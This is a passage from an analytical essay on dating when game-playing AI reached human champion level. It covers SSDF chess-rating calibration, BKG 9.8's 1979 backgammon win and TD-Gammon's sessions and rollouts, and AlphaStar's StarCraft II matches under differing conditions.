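An anchor corrects the whole list only if the rating gaps between programs are the same whether they play people or other programs. Some critics thought the gaps were wider when programs played each other. According to Grottling, a former editor of *Computer Chess Reports*, Irazoqui, believed that such games doubled the real differences in strength. His successor, Larry Kaufman, put the factor at 1.25. Grottling saw no sign of a doubling in the Swedish results, but he thought there might be a real effect smaller than Kaufman's.

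The argument was still going on ten years later, when Tomic (2000), in *How Should SSDF Recalibrate*, wrote on a computer chess forum that the list rated the top programs too high and the bottom ones too low. He argued that the programs all relied on the same main strengths, such as short-range tactics and tuned opening books, so a program slightly better at these would beat the others much more reliably than it would beat people. That August, SSDF subtracted 100 points from every program's rating. If Tomic was right, this was the wrong correction, because it would have pushed the weak programs' ratings even lower when they were already too low.

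A later comparison supports his reasoning. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, a follow-up to *A closer look at chess scalings* by the same author, reports that versions 3 and 13 of the program Stockfish were 631 points apart when the developers tested Stockfish against itself, but 379 points apart on a rating list with many different programs. Testing against closely related opponents had therefore exaggerated the gap by a factor of about 1.7. The pool on the Swedish list was much more varied than in those self-tests, so its factor should be smaller. SSDF also noticed an opposite effect, with the gap between the top and bottom of the list shrinking as members played more games.

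### The year programs passed Kasparov

AI Impacts' end date of 2006 is based on Rybka's 51-point lead over Kasparov's peak rating of 2851. In the table of year-end leaders, the top program is rated 2759 for 2002, 2791 for 2003, 2800 for 2004, 2808 for 2005, 2902 for 2006, 2935 for 2007 and 3238 for 2008. If the anchor for the program ratings was wrong, they are all off by the same amount, but Kasparov's rating is unaffected.

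If the list was 50 points too low, the best program of 2005 had a true rating of 2858, seven points above Kasparov's peak, and the crossing year would be 2005. If the list was 50 points too high, Rybka had a true rating of 2852 in 2006, one point above Kasparov's peak. The crossing year would then be 2006, but two more points of error would delay it to 2007. The table below repeats the calculation for errors of 100 points, the size of SSDF's own correction in 2000, and for Carlsen's later peak of 2882.

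| Error in the level of the list | First year-end rating above 2851 (Kasparov) | First year-end rating above 2882 (Carlsen) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 points too low | 2002 | 2003 |
| 50 points too low | 2005 | 2006 |
| None | 2006 | 2006 |
| 50 points too high | 2006, by one point | 2007 |
| 100 points too high | 2008 | 2008 |

An error of 50 points is quite plausible. SSDF last calibrated its ratings against human players in 2000, when its best program was rated about 2600. By 2006 the top of the list was some 300 points higher, and only games between programs linked it to the 2000 calibration. SSDF also said in 1995 that it used the Swedish scale, whereas Kasparov's 2851 is a FIDE rating. In 2003 the statistician Jeff Sonas again used recent tournaments to check how well the list matched results against people (ChessBase, *Computers vs computers and humans*, 2003).

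Kaufman's factor of 1.25 gives another way to test the date. If the list was right at 2607, the best rating at the end of 2000, but exaggerated every difference above that by this factor, Rybka's 295-point lead over that level would shrink to 236 points. Its rating would then be 2843, just below Kasparov's peak. The same correction gives the best program of 2007 a rating of 2869, so programs would have passed Kasparov's peak in 2007, a year later than the uncorrected ratings suggest. With Irazoqui's factor of two, they would have passed it in 2008.

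The hardware used for the list, by contrast, probably makes 2006 too late, even if the list itself was accurate. An achievement date concerns the best system that existed, including its hardware. The year-end leaders from 2001 to 2007 all ran on the same kind of home computer, with a 1200 MHz Athlon processor. This made the comparison between programs fair, but by 2003 people could buy much faster machines. SSDF estimated in 1995 that doubling a computer's speed added about 70 points. At that rate, the best program of 2003, Shredder 7.04, would have been rated about 2861 on a computer twice as fast, already ahead of Kasparov. The gain from doubling may have been smaller by then, but slightly more than 60 points would have been enough.

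In 2008, SSDF moved some programs to a much faster computer, and the top rating rose by 303 points. *Historic trends in chess AI* quotes an earlier report by Grace, which attributes part of the jump to the new computer and part to a better version of Rybka. The average program on the list gained 120 points at the same time.

*A closer look at chess scalings* uses the Swedish list to arrive at 2005 instead, saying that Shredder 9 had passed human level by that year. Shredder's year-end rating was 2808, 43 points below Kasparov's peak, so the 2005 date holds only with a lower threshold, such as the rating of the best player still active. The post later says that home-computer programs reached Kasparov's level in about 2006, so its two dates reflect different definitions of champion level.

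Even with a fixed threshold, the year can depend on when somebody checks the rating list. When Shredder 7.04 reached 2810 in 2003 after 465 games, ChessBase announced it as the first chess program to break 2800. By the end of the year its rating had fallen to 2791. The announcement would date the passing of 2800 to 2003, but the year-end figures would date it to 2004 or 2005, depending on whether the leader's rating of exactly 2800 in 2004 counts.

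Reports from the time are consistent with a date slightly before 2006. In August 2005, IEEE Spectrum's *Rise of the Machines* said that the balance between grandmasters and machines seemed finally to be tipping. It traced the change to an October 2004 contest in Bilbao, which involved a special-purpose machine rather than an ordinary home computer. *Historic trends in chess AI* says that chess AI became superhuman with Deep Blue's win in 1997, so AI Impacts has published two dates nine years apart.

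### Running old programs again

Researchers can check some of these ratings by running the programs again. *A closer look at chess scalings* took the reverse approach, giving a modern program only as much computing power as an old computer could have supplied. It started with Stockfish 8 examining about 17.5 million positions per move, at a rating of 3302, and repeatedly halved the number of positions. The first halving lowered the rating by 14 points and the twelfth lowered it by 335, to 1903. Assuming a fixed 70 points per doubling is therefore unreliable over a wide range of speeds.

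The author concludes that Stockfish 8 would have matched Kasparov on a home computer from 1997, about ten years before programs of the time did so. The post's measurements suggest that it could have happened earlier. Stockfish had a rating of 2977 when it examined about 137,000 positions per move. A 75 MHz Pentium from 1995, running at 6,200 positions per second, could examine that many in the 22.5 seconds per move on which the baseline rating depends. At three minutes per move, the usual rate in serious tournaments, even a 386 computer from 1989 would have examined 180,000. The choice of time control alone can therefore change the estimated date by several years. The author warns that matching speeds to years could be wrong by a factor of a few, and that going back very far is difficult because Stockfish 8 needed recompiling for reduced instruction sets.

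The experiment doesn't change the achievement date, because Stockfish 8 did not exist in 1997. It is evidence that better programming could have brought that date forward by years on the hardware available then. Finding out how well programs of the time played requires running those programs.

*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* was meant to use Fritz, one of the leading programs of 1997, but versions from before 2001 work only with their maker's own interface, and the author found no way to connect them to modern testing software. He instead used Rebel 6.0, which its programmer, Ed Schröder, had adapted. Rebel still needed an extra second per move to avoid losing on the clock.

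Rebel then lost all 1,000 games against a current version of Stockfish, so the match gave no measure of how far behind it was. The post cites ratings of 2415 for Rebel on a 90 MHz Pentium and 3544 for Stockfish 13, the previous version, a gap of 1,129 points. The post's estimate for that gap is one draw in 2,199 games, whereas the Elo formula gives about one in 333. Either way, the test would need thousands of games to produce a useful number of draws. SSDF had a rule against matches between opponents more than 400 points apart, because it considered the results meaningless.

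A better test would use programs closer in strength. *The SSDF rating list, 2020-07, in memoriam Tony Hedlund* (Sandin and Haworth, 2020) lists results for 391 computers from more than 153,000 games, so any old program that still runs has plenty of suitable opponents. Somebody could play Shredder 7.04, Shredder 9 and Rybka 1.2 against such opponents at tournament speed, once on a 1200 MHz Athlon and once on the fastest home computer of each program's release year. That would replace the assumed 70 points per doubling with a measurement and show whether 2003 is a realistic date for the crossing.

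The anchor to human ratings is harder to recover. New games against people would test the old programs against players who have spent years studying with much stronger programs. AI Impacts suspects that even Carlsen's rating of 2882 is higher than it would have been without chess programs to learn from. Rybka 1.2 might do worse against today's grandmasters than it would have in 2006, for the same reason that Grottling thought the programs of 1984 had lost ground by 1990.

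## What a win in a short match can show

A win against a champion shows when AI reached champion level only if a clearly weaker program would probably have lost, and in a short match a weaker program often has a good chance of winning. A match still seems easier to date from than a rating, because it has a specific day, opponent and score, and nobody has to compare ratings from two different pools.

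Backgammon makes the problem plain because the players roll dice. Each player moves 15 checkers around the board, and the first to take all of them off wins the game. An ordinary win is worth one point, a gammon, in which the loser has taken no checkers off, is worth two, and a rare backgammon is worth three. Before rolling, a player can offer to double the stake. An opponent who declines loses the game at the current stake. An opponent who accepts plays on at the doubled stake, and only that player can make the next double. The first player to reach an agreed number of points wins the match.

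### BKG 9.8 against Luigi Villa

On 15 July 1979 in Monte Carlo, the program BKG 9.8 beat Luigi Villa of Italy, the new world champion, 7–1 in an exhibition match to 7 points. Each side put up half of the $5,000 purse. Hans Berliner, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and a former world champion of correspondence chess, wrote the program. *Backgammon Computer Program Beats World Champion* (Berliner, 1980) claimed that no machine had before beaten a world champion "of a recognized intellectual activity" in a direct test of skill. Berliner called the win the most important result so far in contests between machines and people.

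The match lasted only five games. Berliner (1980), in *Computer Backgammon*, an article for *Scientific American*, described each of them.

| Game | What happened | Score, program first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The program doubled early, Villa accepted, and the program won | 2–0 |
| 2 | The program doubled and Villa declined, though experts thought he should have accepted | 3–0 |
| 3 | Villa doubled and the program wrongly accepted; it later hit an exposed checker and won by redoubling | 5–0 |
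| 4 | Villa doubled and the program declined | 5–1 |
| 5 | Villa doubled, the program accepted, and it came from behind to win the race | 7–1 |

Berliner admitted that his program was lucky to win the third and fifth games. In the fifth, it was well behind when the two sides began racing home. Over the next 12 turns each, it rolled 31 pips (steps on the board) more than Villa. The standard deviation is 4.3 pips for a single roll, and so about 21 pips for the difference over these 24 rolls, which means luck at least this good comes about 7% of the time. Even then the program had only about a 20% chance of winning, but it rolled a double six and took off its last four checkers. If Villa had won the third and fifth games without a gammon, at the stakes he had set by doubling, he would have been leading 5–3.

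Berliner analysed the games a few weeks later and concluded that "Villa played better". The program had a real choice of moves on 73 turns, and it didn't make the best play on eight of them. Berliner also gave the program the 80 positions in which Villa had had a choice. It picked Villa's move in 51 of them. In the other 29, its move was clearly better than Villa's once and clearly worse seven times. Berliner left the remaining 21 undecided because he thought judging them required better players than himself. He had been little more than a beginner when he started the project, and he thought he was still only slightly better than the program, so his count of eight errors is probably too low.

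Two leading players, Woolsey and Goulding (1982), were more critical of the program. In *Programming Computers to Play Backgammon*, they granted that it had played surprisingly well as a whole, but picked out moves from the match that a good player would have avoided. In one position it kept its home board tidy for a single turn, although 16 of the 36 possible rolls on its next turn (those with a 5 or a 6 but no 2) would force it to give up an important point. They blamed the program's inability to look ahead and told the world's top players that they "need not be concerned" yet.

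Berliner himself rated BKG as advanced intermediate. Bill Robertie, a former world champion, later estimated that it would have lost 0.3 to 0.4 points per game to the best players. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) reports this estimate and gives a loss of 0.66 points per game for the best commercial program before Tesauro's TD-Gammon. BKG was therefore well ahead of commercial programs, but only at the top of amateur level or the bottom of expert level.

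Tesauro wrongly calls the Villa match BKG's only public appearance. An earlier version lost both its matches at a university championship in 1978. In May 1979, version 9.7 won two matches in a tournament for intermediate players in California, then lost to the eventual winner. In October, version 9.8 beat Barbara Glazer, the winner of a strong Chicago tournament, in a single game. The loss to an intermediate player, two months before the Villa match, is also weak evidence, but it counts against champion level and is missing from any history that mentions only the Villa match.

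Villa may also have underestimated his opponent. The organisers had connected the program to a robot that bumped into things and got tangled in the stage curtain at the opening ceremony. Most players expected the program to be no better than the weak machines sold in shops. But Berliner thought $5,000 should make even a world champion play seriously, and he found no serious errors by Villa when he analysed the match, so overconfidence probably mattered less than the dice.

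### What "world champion" meant in 1979

Villa was world champion because he had won that week's tournament in Monte Carlo. Robertie (1980), in *1979 Monte Carlo World Championship*, says Villa was regarded as Italy's best player and recounts his 25-point final against Jeff Westheimer of the United States. Westheimer led 15–5 and later 21–13, when a gammon would have won him the title. Robertie thought Westheimer then chose a move that "might have cost the World Championship". Villa won that game with a doubled gammon, worth four points, after Westheimer threw what Robertie called three nightmare rolls in a row. Villa went on to win the match 25–22.

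Winning a knockout title shows that a player is very strong, but not that they are the best in the world. In a five-round knockout, a player with a 65% chance in every match wins only about 12% of the time. Beating the 1979 champion would therefore be imperfect evidence of champion level even in a match long enough to remove most of the luck.

### How often the weaker player wins

FIBS, an early internet server for backgammon, rates its players with a formula that takes the length of the match into account:

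P = 1 / (1 + 10^(D√N / 2000))

P is the weaker player's chance of winning, D is the difference in rating and N is the number of points needed to win the match. A player rated 200 points below the opponent wins a 1-point match about 44% of the time, a 7-point match 35% of the time and a 25-point match 24% of the time. A match would have to be played to about 164 points to reduce the weaker player's chance to 5%.

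Estimates from 1979 are close to this. Paul Magriel, a former world champion who had advised Berliner on the program, gave it a 35% to 40% chance before the match. Bookmakers in Monte Carlo offered 3 to 2 on the program and 1 to 2 on Villa, which gives the program a 37.5% chance once their margin is removed. Berliner thought a good intermediate player would have about a one-in-three chance against a world-class player in a 7-point match, and a much smaller chance in a 25-point match. Under the FIBS formula, a one-in-three chance in a 7-point match corresponds to a rating gap of about 228, which gives the weaker player a 21% chance in a 25-point match.

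By these figures, a program as good as Villa would have won the match half the time and a good intermediate player a third of the time, so the win was roughly 1.5 times as likely if the program was Villa's equal than if it was a good intermediate player. Someone who had thought beforehand that the program was nine times as likely to be a good intermediate player as to be Villa's equal should still have thought it six times as likely after the match. The one-sided score strengthens the evidence only a little, because doubling turned four won games into seven points.

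Chess has no dice, so a short match there contains less luck, although Deep Blue's win over Kasparov also came from only six games.

### TD-Gammon's four sessions

Gerald Tesauro of IBM wrote TD-Gammon, a neural network that learned backgammon mainly by playing against itself. It started with random moves. As it played, it adjusted its evaluation of each position towards its evaluation of the next one, and at the end of a game towards the actual result. Between 1991 and 1998, successive versions played four sessions against leading players. Each game counted separately instead of towards a match with a fixed winning score, so the natural measure is points per game, the average stake won or lost.

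Converting a session's result into an estimate of strength requires the standard deviation of a single game. With n games and a standard deviation of σ, the 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × σ / √n

The value of σ depends on how often players double and how many gammons they win. The intervals in the table assume σ = 3 points, which would be about right if, in every 100 games, 35 were worth one point, 38 were worth two points, 21 were worth four points and 6 were worth eight points. The opponents and results for the first three sessions come from Tesauro, and the result for 1998 comes from *TD Gammon*, an encyclopedia article that lists the program's versions.

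| Year and version | Opponents | Games | Net points | Points per game | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991, version 1.0 | Robertie, Magriel and Malcolm Davis | 51 | −13 | −0.25 | −1.08 to +0.57 |
| 1992, version 2.0 | Several top players at the World Cup | 38 | −7 | −0.18 | −1.14 to +0.77 |
| 1993, version 2.1 | Robertie | 40 | −1 | −0.03 | −0.95 to +0.90 |
| 1998, version 3.1 | Davis | 100 | −8 | −0.08 | −0.67 to +0.51 |

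Every interval includes zero, so no session shows that the people were better than the program. This conclusion doesn't depend on assuming that σ is 3. Every game of backgammon is worth at least one point, so σ can't be much below 1 when the average result is close to zero. Even with the smallest possible σ, the margin for 1991 would be about 0.27 points, slightly more than the average loss of 0.25.

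But every interval also includes a loss of 0.3 to 0.4 points per game, which is what Robertie expected from BKG. Judging by the scores alone, the TD-Gammon of 1998 might have been no better than the BKG of 1979. The losses seem to shrink from 1991 to 1998, but this is weak evidence of improvement because the first and last sessions differ by 0.17 points per game, with a margin of error of about 1 point either way.

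A single game could also decide who won a session. In 1993, Robertie was behind until the last game, which put him ahead by one point. In 1998, the program redoubled to 8 at the wrong moment in the 16th game. Davis and Tesauro's analysis of the session estimated that this decision lost the program 0.9 points on average. But with the stake at 8, the difference between winning and losing the game was at least 16 points, twice Davis's winning margin for the whole session.

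The players would need about 3,500 games to bring the margin of error down to 0.1 points per game. Even then, they would detect a true difference of 0.1 only about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it would take about 7,000 games. *Learning from the Machine* (Robertie, 1993) transcribes the 31 games Robertie played against TD-Gammon in October 1991, which took most of a day. At 31 games a day, 3,500 games would take 113 days, during which the human player might tire, improve or lose interest.

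Experts' opinions of TD-Gammon therefore can't have come from the scores alone. After the 1991 games, Robertie estimated that an expert like him would do well to win 0.2 to 0.25 points per game. Tesauro noted that the 51-game result was consistent with this estimate, but it was also consistent with a loss of a full point per game. After the 1993 session, Robertie judged the program to be within a few hundredths of a point of the best human players, and thought it would be the favourite in a long session because it never got tired or careless. Forty games can't measure a difference that small, but his judgement is useful because he had studied the program's moves. Kit Woolsey, then one of the world's highest-rated players, also analysed dozens of its games and said that its judgement of positions was far better than his own.

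### Judging moves instead of results

Woolsey used a method called a rollout. To compare two moves, a computer sets up the position after each one and plays it to the end thousands of times with different dice, choosing the moves for both sides. The average result for each position is its equity, the number of points it is worth to the player. If one move has an equity of +0.12 and the other +0.05, a player who chooses the second loses 0.07 points, whatever the later rolls are. Adding up these losses over a session and dividing by the number of games gives the points per game that a player lost through mistakes.

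Because this method ignores who happened to roll well, it can get useful information from far fewer games, but it needs a great deal of computing. *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search* (2025), which Tesauro and Galperin wrote in 1996, reports that good moves often differ by only about 0.01 points. They concluded that each candidate move could need 10,000 playouts or more.

Tesauro later used rollouts to reanalyse the games of 1993 and 1998. *TD Gammon* gives the average loss from each side's mistakes, separately for checker moves and doubling decisions in 1993, and for checker moves in 1998.

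| Session | Decisions | TD-Gammon's loss per game | Human player's loss per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993, against Robertie | Moves | 0.163 | 0.188 |
| 1993, against Robertie | Doubling | 0.013 | 0.081 |
| 1998, against Davis | Moves | 0.050 | 0.183 |

On these figures TD-Gammon was the better player in both sessions, although it lost both. In 1993 its total advantage was 0.093 points per game, or about 4 points over 40 games. It lost by 1 point, about 5 points below what its advantage predicted, but the standard deviation from luck alone was 19 points. In 1998 its advantage in moves was worth about 13 points over 100 games, or about 12 after subtracting the bad redouble. It finished about 20 points below that, and the standard deviation was 30 points. Both results are consistent with the rollouts, but only a very large difference could have contradicted them.

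The case for 1993 is much weaker than the case for 1998. A single mistake that lost one point would add 0.025 to a player's average over 40 games, which was the entire difference between the two players' moves that year. Almost three-quarters of TD-Gammon's total advantage came from doubling. Tesauro warned that rollouts by intermediate programs are less reliable for doubling decisions than for moves, although experts trusted TD-Gammon's own rollouts for both. Robertie had listed minor doubling errors among the program's few remaining faults, but according to the rollouts, his own doubling errors lost about six times as many points as the program's.

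### A program as the judge

In a rollout, a program plays both sides, and it makes mistakes. If it handles some kind of position badly, the average result will reflect that bad play. The danger is greater when the program used for the rollout resembles the one being evaluated. *Programming backgammon using self-teaching neural nets* (2002), by Tesauro, says that several other programmers had repeated TD-Gammon's success with similar networks. Two programs that learned in the same way could mistakenly prefer the same positions. The rollout would then count a human's better move as a mistake and miss the evaluated program's actual mistake.

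The problem is probably usually small. A program tends to make similar errors in similar positions, and these mostly cancel when it compares two moves from the same position. TD-Gammon's estimates of equity were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, yet it could still put the moves in the right order. Experts also came to trust rollouts from an earlier program, Expert Backgammon, for moves in ordinary positions without too much contact between the two sides, even though it did not play at expert level.

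Tournament play gave some outside support. For about 30 years, nearly all experts had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by leaving a checker exposed on a valuable point and hoping to cover it later. In 1992, Robertie published a TD-Gammon rollout that favoured splitting the two rear checkers instead. A few top players tried the new move and did well with it, and within a few years almost everyone had switched. Some of them may have followed the program or the winners without testing the move themselves, so the change isn't fully independent evidence. Still, players with money and titles at stake had a strong reason to go back if the new move lost them games.

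That support covers openings better than the positions where TD-Gammon was weak. Woolsey thought its technique was less than perfect when bringing its checkers home past an opponent who still held a point there. If the judge has the same weakness, rollouts of such positions could unfairly favour TD-Gammon.

If the rollouts measured TD-Gammon's mistakes correctly but overstated Robertie's, an error of 0.025 points per game would wipe out the program's 1993 lead in moves. That is only 13% of the loss the rollouts assigned to Robertie's moves. Wiping out the program's total lead would take an error of 35% of his combined loss from moves and doubling. For 1998, about 73% of the loss assigned to Davis's moves would have to be false, which is hard to reconcile with how useful human experts found rollouts. Each of these figures would be lower if the rollouts also missed some of the program's mistakes.

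Researchers could test the judge by giving the same games to several modern programs. Backgammon Galore's *Backgammon Articles*, an index of writing on the game, lists GNU Backgammon, a strong free program, and two studies comparing the strength of the leading programs. Most of these programs are also neural networks, so agreement among them would be better evidence against a fault in one program than against a fault in neural networks in general.

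A better check would use the game results but remove most of the luck. After each roll, a program can compare the value of the position with its average value over all 36 possible rolls. The difference estimates how lucky the roll was, and subtracting these estimates from the final score gives a much steadier measure of skill. With fair dice, the estimated luck averages out to zero even if the program values positions badly, so bad valuations make the correction less effective but don't favour either player.

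David Montgomery described this idea, called variance reduction, for rollouts in 2000. According to Backgammon Galore's summary, he found that 100 games with variance reduction might be as accurate as 2,500 without it. If the gain were as large for a session against a person, the margin of error for the 100 games of 1998 would fall from about 0.59 points per game to about 0.12. That would be just small enough to check an advantage of 0.13 without relying on the judge's opinion of Davis's moves.

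### Three candidate dates

BKG reached champion level in 1979 only if beating the current titleholder once is enough. By that rule, a good intermediate player would have had about a one-in-three chance of qualifying as champion level in the Monte Carlo match. Berliner's own analysis and Robertie's estimate both put BKG well below the best players. The match is still a milestone because it was the first time a program beat a reigning world champion at a board or card game.

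*TD-Gammon, a Self-Teaching Backgammon Program, Achieves Master-Level Play* (Tesauro, 1994) described the latest version of the program as "extremely close" to the world's best players, but did not say that it equalled them. Anyone who dates champion level to 1993 therefore has to count near-equality as enough. They also have to trust either the experts' reading of the program's moves or a rollout advantage that comes mostly from doubling.

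A date of 1998 requires trusting the rollouts over the score, since Davis won the session, and treating Davis as representative of the best human play. The program's measured advantage in moves is large enough to remain even if the rollouts were considerably biased. In his 2002 paper, Tesauro goes further than in his earlier ones and claims that TD-Gammon plays better than even the best humans.

The change may have come between those two sessions. *TD Gammon* estimates that version 3.0, from 1995, was 0.07 to 0.08 points per game stronger than version 2.1. If Robertie was right that version 2.1 was within a few hundredths of a point of the best players, that improvement would have put version 3.0 ahead of them.

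Judged by quality of play, backgammon programs reached champion level between 1991 and 1998. In 1991, Robertie still expected the best players to win 0.2 to 0.25 points per game. Moving the date from 1979 to 1998 adds 19 years, almost as long as the two decades that Grace gave for backgammon's entire crossing. If champion level also requires a winning score, none of the four sessions counts, because TD-Gammon lost them all. Version 3.0 won a 25-point match against the expert Neil Kazaross, but by the FIBS formula a player rated 200 points below him would win such a match about 24% of the time.

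## Exhibition matches under special conditions

A match result can show when AI reached a level only for the task the two sides played. Exhibition matches are held for show or as tests outside regular competition, and their organisers can change that task in many ways. They can give the weaker side a handicap or reduce the rules so that the program plays only part of the game. They choose how the program receives the position and enters its moves, how fast it may act and how long each side may think. They also control how much the human player learns about the program beforehand. The time limit may affect a result, which could explain why Hellman only drew his hurried game against Samuel's checkers program.

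A result from special conditions is still useful if writers state those conditions with the date. It becomes misleading when a later writer omits them and gives the year as the date for the full game. DeepMind's StarCraft II program AlphaStar is a good case to study because DeepMind tested it under three sets of conditions in less than a year.

### AlphaStar's ten wins

StarCraft II is a real-time game in which two players gather resources, build bases and armies, and try to destroy each other's base. Each plays one of three races (Protoss, Terran or Zerg), which need different strategies, and professionals usually specialise in one. Success depends both on good decisions and on the ability to give dozens of units precise orders very quickly.

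On 12 December 2018, AlphaStar beat Dario Wünsch, a professional known as TLO, by five games to none. TLO specialised in Zerg but had to play Protoss because DeepMind had trained AlphaStar only for Protoss against Protoss. On 19 December, AlphaStar beat Grzegorz Komincz, a Protoss specialist known as MaNa, by the same score. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) rates TLO's Protoss play at the level of Grandmaster, the top league of the game's online ladder, and counts MaNa among the ten strongest Protoss players. Irpan (2019), a machine-learning researcher, noted that AlphaStar's wins all came on one map.

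The rules of the matches were unrestricted, and DeepMind described them as taking place "without any game restrictions", but AlphaStar did not play through a screen, mouse and keyboard. The game engine sent it a list of units and their properties, and it sent back orders with exact coordinates. It could observe every part of the map that its units had revealed at the same time, while a human player sees only a small part in detail and has to keep moving the camera.

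The two professionals also had little chance to learn about their opponent. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, counts 11 different AlphaStar agents in the 11 games that TLO and MaNa played, including a later game in January. In an ordinary five-game match, a professional who loses the first game can adapt, but a weakness that MaNa noticed in one agent might not exist in the next.

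DeepMind kept all ten wins secret until 24 January 2019. The win over MaNa therefore has an achievement date in 2018 and a disclosure date 36 days later, in 2019. On 3 November 2018 Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, had told an audience that it was "still a bit early in the research" for people to play against the program. The agents that beat MaNa came from a 14-day training run, so unless DeepMind had an equally strong earlier version, the program can't have reached that level long before the match.

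### Average speed and speed in battle

DeepMind answered the charge of unfair speed mainly by citing averages. Over the ten games, AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. It took an average of 350 milliseconds to react, and it shifted its attention between parts of the map about 30 times a minute, about as often as the two professionals did. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking, quicker reactions or its direct connection to the game.

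Average actions per minute is a poor measure here because people make many actions that achieve nothing. Korzekwa played one game normally, at 50 actions per minute, and another with as many pointless clicks and key presses as he could manage, at 130. He thought both games went about equally well. TLO's very high figure came from rapid-fire hotkeys, as DeepMind explained in a clarification five days after the announcement. DeepMind also acknowledged in the clarification that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

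Korzekwa then went through the recordings and found that in the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged 180 actions per minute to MaNa's 270. In their fastest five seconds, AlphaStar reached a rate of 495 and MaNa 615. But MaNa's peak came early in the game, when he was switching back and forth between his workers and his main building without giving either any orders, while AlphaStar's came during the battle that probably won the game.

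Korzekwa also measured five-second peaks in actions per minute in 15 games between professionals. The peaks often reached 550 to 600 outside combat but were mostly between 200 and 350 in combat. Some combat peaks were higher, but after discounting pointless actions and orders unrelated to the fighting, he could not confirm that anyone had exceeded about 400 to 450. In its games against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged more than 400 over five seconds of combat 14 times, and it exceeded 500 six times. It peaked at almost 500 or more in every game it won against MaNa, whereas one professional won a game with a combat peak of only 215.

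These measurements are rough. Korzekwa, who is not an expert player, judged by eye when a player was mainly fighting, and his software mistimed some events by a few seconds, which matters when each window lasts only five seconds. But the difference is large, and AlphaStar's orders were also perfectly accurate. Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar probably won through speed, though he thought this was harder to prove than many critics believed. His figures are good evidence that AlphaStar had an advantage people lack, but we can't infer from them how many of the ten games it would have won without it.

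A later experiment slightly complicates the critics' case. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues trained agents with different limits on their actions. A much tighter limit made the agents significantly worse, as the critics would expect, but so did a looser one. The researchers suggest that agents allowed more actions focus on perfecting small fights instead of learning varied strategies. The experiment used a simplified version of the training on one map, so it doesn't settle why AlphaStar won in December.

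### The loss with a camera

During the broadcast of 24 January 2019, MaNa played one more game, live, against a version of AlphaStar that had to move a camera as people do. He won after finding that AlphaStar handled its units badly when he kept harassing it. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1* stressed that AlphaStar lost once it no longer had one of its superhuman advantages.

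This version had also trained for only seven days, half as long as the agents that beat MaNa in December. In DeepMind's internal games, agents with about that much training lost to the December agents 94% of the time. Korzekwa suspects that the camera and the short training explain most of the loss. He also considers the possibility that all the agents had flaws a skilled player could exploit, and that MaNa finally found one. If so, the December score depended partly on MaNa playing each agent only once.

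DeepMind argued that the camera restriction made little difference, because the camera version had passed 7000 on an internal leaderboard and was almost as strong as a version without the restriction. That rating put the camera version well above MaNa, but it came from games against other AlphaStar agents, and the Stockfish self-tests showed for chess that ratings from closely related programs can be misleading. MaNa then won the only game against the camera version. One game is far too little to refute a rating, but it was DeepMind's only result for this version against a person, so in January 2019 nobody had shown that AlphaStar could play at a professional level with a camera.

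### The anonymous ladder games

On 10 July 2019, DeepMind and the game's publisher, Blizzard, announced that AlphaStar would play on the European ladder. Its opponents had agreed to take part in the experiment but weren't told which games were against a program. AlphaStar now had to view the map through the game's camera, and it could make at most 22 actions in any five seconds. It played all three races on four maps.

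The limit of 22 actions in five seconds was looser than it sounds. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a second post with the same main title as the January one, explains that each action could count as up to three on the game's own counter, so the limit allowed up to 792 counted actions per minute. In practice AlphaStar seems to have played much more slowly. In recordings that players had posted of games against suspected AlphaStar accounts, the highest peaks Korzekwa found were about 380 per minute, outside combat.

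Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reports that players uncovered AlphaStar's secret accounts after 50 games, when they noticed three that had all played exactly the same number of games over a similar period. The recordings also showed actions that would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, for a person. Vinyals and colleagues ended that stage of the test while AlphaStar's rating was still rising. They tested the final version, which had trained for 44 days, on several accounts to make it harder to spot.

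The final version played 90 games, 30 with each race, and won 61. Its ratings were 6275 with Protoss, 6048 with Terran and 5835 with Zerg, which put it at Grandmaster level with all three and, on average, in the top 0.15% of about 90,000 ranked players in Europe. That corresponds to roughly the best 135. The ladder's ratings work much like Elo ratings, but Blizzard's model predicts the chance of winning with a normal distribution:

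P = Φ((r − r′) / 568)

P is a player's chance of winning, r is that player's rating, r′ is the opponent's rating, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Vinyals and colleagues checked their method on TLO's 200 most recent games, which gave him a rating of 6334. By this formula, AlphaStar would have beaten TLO in about 46% of games with Protoss, 31% with Terran and 19% with Zerg. It had won all five of their games in December, when TLO was playing a race he didn't specialise in and AlphaStar didn't have to move a camera.

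DeepMind had estimated the rating of the December agents that beat MaNa at almost 7000, well above what the final version reached after three times as much training. The new limits may explain the whole gap, but the final version also had to learn three races and more maps, and DeepMind's estimate may have been too high.

The ladder games are much better evidence of expert level than the December matches, because they involved many opponents, ordinary rules and an interface closer to a human player's. AlphaStar still had the advantages of selecting any group of units directly and receiving information that people must work out or remember, such as an opponent's armour upgrades. TLO said its control no longer felt superhuman and the games felt "very fair", but he co-authored the paper and had helped DeepMind set the limits, so his approval is not independent. Anonymity probably also helped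 AlphaStar, because opponents who didn't know they were facing it couldn't prepare to exploit its weaknesses. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't directly measure how well it would withstand repeated attempts to exploit them.

Nobody involved claimed that AlphaStar had reached champion level. Vinyals estimated that 50 to 100 players worldwide could probably still beat it (Kahn, 2019, *Artificial Intelligence Can Now Beat Nearly Everyone at Video Game Starcraft 2*). Dave Churchill, a computer scientist who studies StarCraft programs, told Scientific American that AlphaStar was "not yet even close to playing at a world champion level".

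The table gives the date that each set of conditions supports.

| Conditions | What AlphaStar showed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-map view, fast bursts, one map, Protoss only; TLO not playing his main race | Wins over a Grandmaster-level Protoss player | 12 December 2018 |
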